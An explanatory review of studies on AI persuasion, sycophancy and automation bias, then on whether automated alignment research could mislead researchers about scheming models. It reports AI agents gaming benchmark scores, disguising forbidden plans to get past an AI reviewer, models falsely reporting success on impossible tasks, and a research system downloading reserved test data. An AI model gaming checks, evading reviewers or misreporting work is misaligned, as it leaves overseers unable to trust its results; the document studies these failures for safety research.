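In Chanda's study the tool made its mistakes naturally, possibly on the same questions that doctors found hardest. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

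Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the second group's scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered its scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

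The trial shows that wrong advice is worse for doctors than right advice, even for doctors trained to question it. It doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than none, because the comparison group also had AI help. Some of the 14 points could come from right advice helping the comparison group rather than from wrong advice doing harm.

An older experiment with radiologists gives a better idea of how much experience matters, although it did not involve a language model. As the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The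 very experienced radiologists lost about 37 points rather than 60, but they still misclassified most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

These radiologists did much worse than the physicians in Xu's study. One possible reason is that the AI's first suggestions were all correct, much like the perfect record that made Jones's adviser so hard to resist. The tasks also differed, and no experiment has varied both experience and the AI's record. None of these studies had a model argue back and forth with specialists about their own subject, so they can't show how well expertise protects people in the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade lay people best.

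### When the model agrees with the user

Users have a reason to check advice that disagrees with them, but a sycophantic model may give them no such reason, because it strengthens a belief they already hold. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. They consider someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever explanation made the evidence more likely. The person tells a chatbot their current guess, receives examples chosen to fit it, and mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

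Suppose that someone is trying to work out the rule behind a set of number triples. They think there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers". Say 100 triples fit the broad rule, and ten of those also fit the narrow one. The person states the narrow rule, and the chatbot obligingly offers 8-10-12. That triple had a 1 in 10 chance of turning up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so the person's belief in the narrow rule becomes

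$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.060}{0.064} \approx 0.94$$

One example has raised their confidence in the narrow rule from 60% to 94%, but the chatbot would have chosen an example that fits the narrow rule whether or not that rule was true. If the broad rule is the true one, a random triple that fits it would have disproved the narrow rule nine times in ten.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such people learns nothing on average. If $d_0$ is the original evidence, $d_1$ the chatbot's example and $h$ any hypothesis, then

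$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The average covers the guesses people might state, weighted by how likely they think each one is, and the examples the chatbot might give in response. In the illustration, 60% of people state the narrow rule and end up 94% sure of it. The other 40% state the broad rule. For a tenth of this second group, the chatbot picks by chance a triple that rises by two, which also makes them 94% sure of the narrow rule. The rest see an example that disproves the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 60%, so the group is no closer to the truth even though its members have become surer.

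The researchers tested this idea on 557 people recruited online. The hidden rule was "all even numbers", and everyone began with the triple 2-4-6. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another triple from GPT-5.1. With the model's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Instructing the model to confirm each guess gave similar results (8.4% and 9.5 points). When the triples were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most people who saw these unbiased examples still failed to find the rule, so the main benefit was that they became less confident.

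The task was artificial in a way that favoured the prediction. Participants couldn't propose their own triples, so the model controlled all the evidence they saw. In the random group, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the model confirmed.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result across a much wider range of problems. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet talking with it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions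 with a correct answer. It also drew people away from their initial leanings, narrowing the gap between those who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic by telling it to increase users' confidence in their leaning, the gap narrowed less, but it was no wider than without a conversation. Yet 82.3% of the 249 social and computer scientists they surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

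The two experiments probably had different results because the model gave participants different information. In the number game, a participant might see only examples that fitted a wrong guess. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and the model could also explain how to work out a tax bill. People have usually thought of some reasons for their own view already, so an unfamiliar objection may teach them more than another point in favour. If this is right, sycophancy is most dangerous when the model also chooses which evidence the user sees, as in a literature search that returns only supporting papers. Users would struggle to notice the problem, because the default chatbots raised participants' confidence in both experiments but improved their accuracy only in the decision tasks.

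## Could persuasive AI work mislead researchers about progress in alignment?

The closest evidence on whether AI-written work misleads researchers comes from research ideas, which people must judge before anyone knows whether they work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared how good such ideas looked before they were tried with how they turned out.

In an earlier study, experts had rated proposals for research on language models, some written by human researchers and others by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

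| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On every measure, the AI's ideas initially scored higher than the human ones, but their scores then fell significantly more. Their final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, though the difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but it does not show that the AI's ideas were worse.

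Nobody had told the system to be persuasive, and a proposal can look good simply because it leaves out practical obstacles. Newer models may also have better ideas. But the scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases, so first impressions were a poor guide to results, and only the experiments exposed this.

### An argument that needs no deception

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research cannot count on that kind of correction. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research, with each generation helping to study the next. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

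Bowkis and colleagues think such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, leading developers to release a dangerous model by mistake. They assume the agents doing the research are not scheming. The assessment could still be wrong if the agents make errors that neither they nor their human reviewers notice.

### Safety assessments depend on judgments without clear criteria

Developers can't put an advanced model in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge what the results imply about the real model. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is also systematically flawed.

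Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about much of this work. He thinks empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run an experiment, interpret it, and test what their interpretation predicts. People have a fairly good record of judging such work in physics and biology, so they should be able to judge it when an AI does it. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, where people can check a claim only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or futurism. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, is at least partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His argument is therefore more reassuring about individual experiments than about the overall assessment of safety.

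Some alignment problems allow an even simpler check, a numerical score. The experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, used one in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This imitates humans supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model after weak teaching} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model at its best} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

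Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and recovered 0.97.

A persuasive write-up could not have raised that score, but the agents found other ways to game it. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the code and read off the answer it was supposed to predict. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

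The legitimate methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

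*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports results on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised methods for training small models, which were then scored on benchmarks. For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems that 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

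Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the agent tried to get a forbidden plan past an AI reviewer by disguising it in the written description. None of those eight reached the top three for its problem. The eight cases are a small but direct example of a model writing about its research to win approval, even though a benchmark decided the final score.

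### Training on approval may leave the errors that reviewers miss

Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours answers with high predicted ratings. This discourages errors that raters notice but not those they miss, and a missed error may even earn a higher rating if it is convincing. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the mistakes left in AI-written research will tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting.

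In an early test, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after RLHF, although it was barely more accurate. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the stories, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another.

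Those results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but not for being right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

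The faulty set-up resembles the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which whoever judges the work lacks the information to tell whether it is right. But it doesn't confirm their prediction. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The model failed to learn the right answers, but it didn't clearly learn to mislead either.

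A later experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports the concern more directly. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These are measures of the model's language, so they don't show how many readers it fooled.

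Current models still misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 in which the coding tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise a false report because they knew the tasks were impossible, but researchers reading a new result lack that advantage. However, human researchers also make mistakes and write to please reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether AI errors are harder to find than human ones.

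### Many studies can share one mistake

An assessment can be wrong even when each study behind it reports its results correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all give evidence that a model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident that the model is safe.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and it then passes ten tests. A safe model always passes, while a scheming model has a one in two chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, and the chance that this model is scheming falls to

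$$\frac{0.5 \times \frac{1}{1024}}{0.5 \times \frac{1}{1024} + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.001, \text{ or } 0.1\%$$

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every time. Its chance of passing all ten becomes $0.1 + 0.9/1024 \approx 0.101$, and the chance that this model is scheming is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.101}{0.5 \times 0.101 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.092, \text{ or } 9.2\%$$

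That is about 90 times the first estimate. A thousand more tests of the same kind would still leave the figure at about 9%. But the number of studies could impress a reader, much as lay people changed their minds more in conversations with a higher density of claims.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of a model have the same training and internal weights. The Anthropic experiments offer some support. When the agents in the April study all began from the same instructions, they quickly settled on similar ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach. However, similar methods do not necessarily contain the same mistake.

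Researchers can reduce the overlap by giving agents different starting points, which helped in April, or by having one company's model check another's work. Safety engineers have also proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. But a map can include only the connections someone has noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the hidden ones.

### Deployment cannot safely serve as the test

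Researchers in other sciences can be wrong for a while without causing serious harm. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. If alignment researchers are wrongly optimistic, a developer could release a misaligned model, and it might cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

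Developers can still test their methods on models that are too weak to do much damage. Chen and colleagues also tested a more relevant case, in which a model helps to align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, training on this data closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

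This is encouraging evidence about ten known problems, but it comes from simulated conversations rather than real use. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that the same methods will keep working on models more capable than people. They suggest, among other things, giving agents research problems that people have solved too recently for the agents to have learned the results in training. Reviewers could then check both the agents' work and their own judgment against a known answer.

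### What carries over from the persuasion experiments

Participants in the persuasion experiments usually had a few minutes and little reason to check what they read. A researcher can spend weeks on a result, inspect the data, rerun the code and ask a sceptical colleague. The large effects on lay people therefore don't show how much an AI-written paper would persuade an expert.

The mistakes people made may carry over better. Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one, and research papers cite many sources. Accurate but selective facts persuaded people of conspiracy theories, and a reviewer could check every result in a safety assessment and still miss what was omitted. Students learned from feedback which advisers to trust, but alignment researchers often have no prompt way to learn the right answer. Political persuasion mostly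 faded within months, but that would not help if a developer had already released the model.

Researchers' advantage of time is also shrinking, because AI can produce work faster than they can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set AI agents to work mainly on optimisation theory and physical science. Within a day, one run had produced more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks they had material for 45 potential papers, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. Most alignment research has no proofs that a computer could verify, so a similar backlog there would be harder to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save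 time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### Searching an AI-written paper for errors

AI can also help with the checking. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight machine-learning researchers. The team planted 36 errors in a paper that an AI had written about its own research on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The errors misrepresented what the code or research records showed. The team removed the most obvious ones beforehand, along with those almost impossible to find in the time available.

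Each participant had an hour to review the paper, with randomly assigned tools. Four had the paper and the code, which they could search by keyword, but could not use AI. The other four also had the complete research record and an AI audit assistant that could answer questions about it and point to the evidence.

Participants with the assistant found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without it. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error, while the other group reported 21, of which 1 matched. The remaining reports may include real faults as well as false alarms. The assistant also made mistakes. In one session it wrongly flagged a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the objection after the participant pointed to a figure in the paper.

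Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it had only four people per group. The comparison also favours the assistant, since most researchers could use some AI tool. Even with help, participants found only about a tenth of the planted errors in the hour.

The trial can't separate the benefit of the assistant from that of the research record, because one group had both. A second experiment, without human reviewers, suggests the record matters a great deal. AI auditors looked for false claims in a list of 50, half of which the researchers had altered. They scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it, where 1 means flagging every false claim and no true ones.

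All of these planted errors contradicted something in the code or the records. A mistaken assumption behind the whole project might contradict nothing there, so the study does not show that an assistant would find one. But an audit assistant did find a serious fault that nobody had planted. During an earlier run, the research system had downloaded the test data reserved for evaluating it. The team restored a saved version from before the download, blocked access to the data, and reran the later work.
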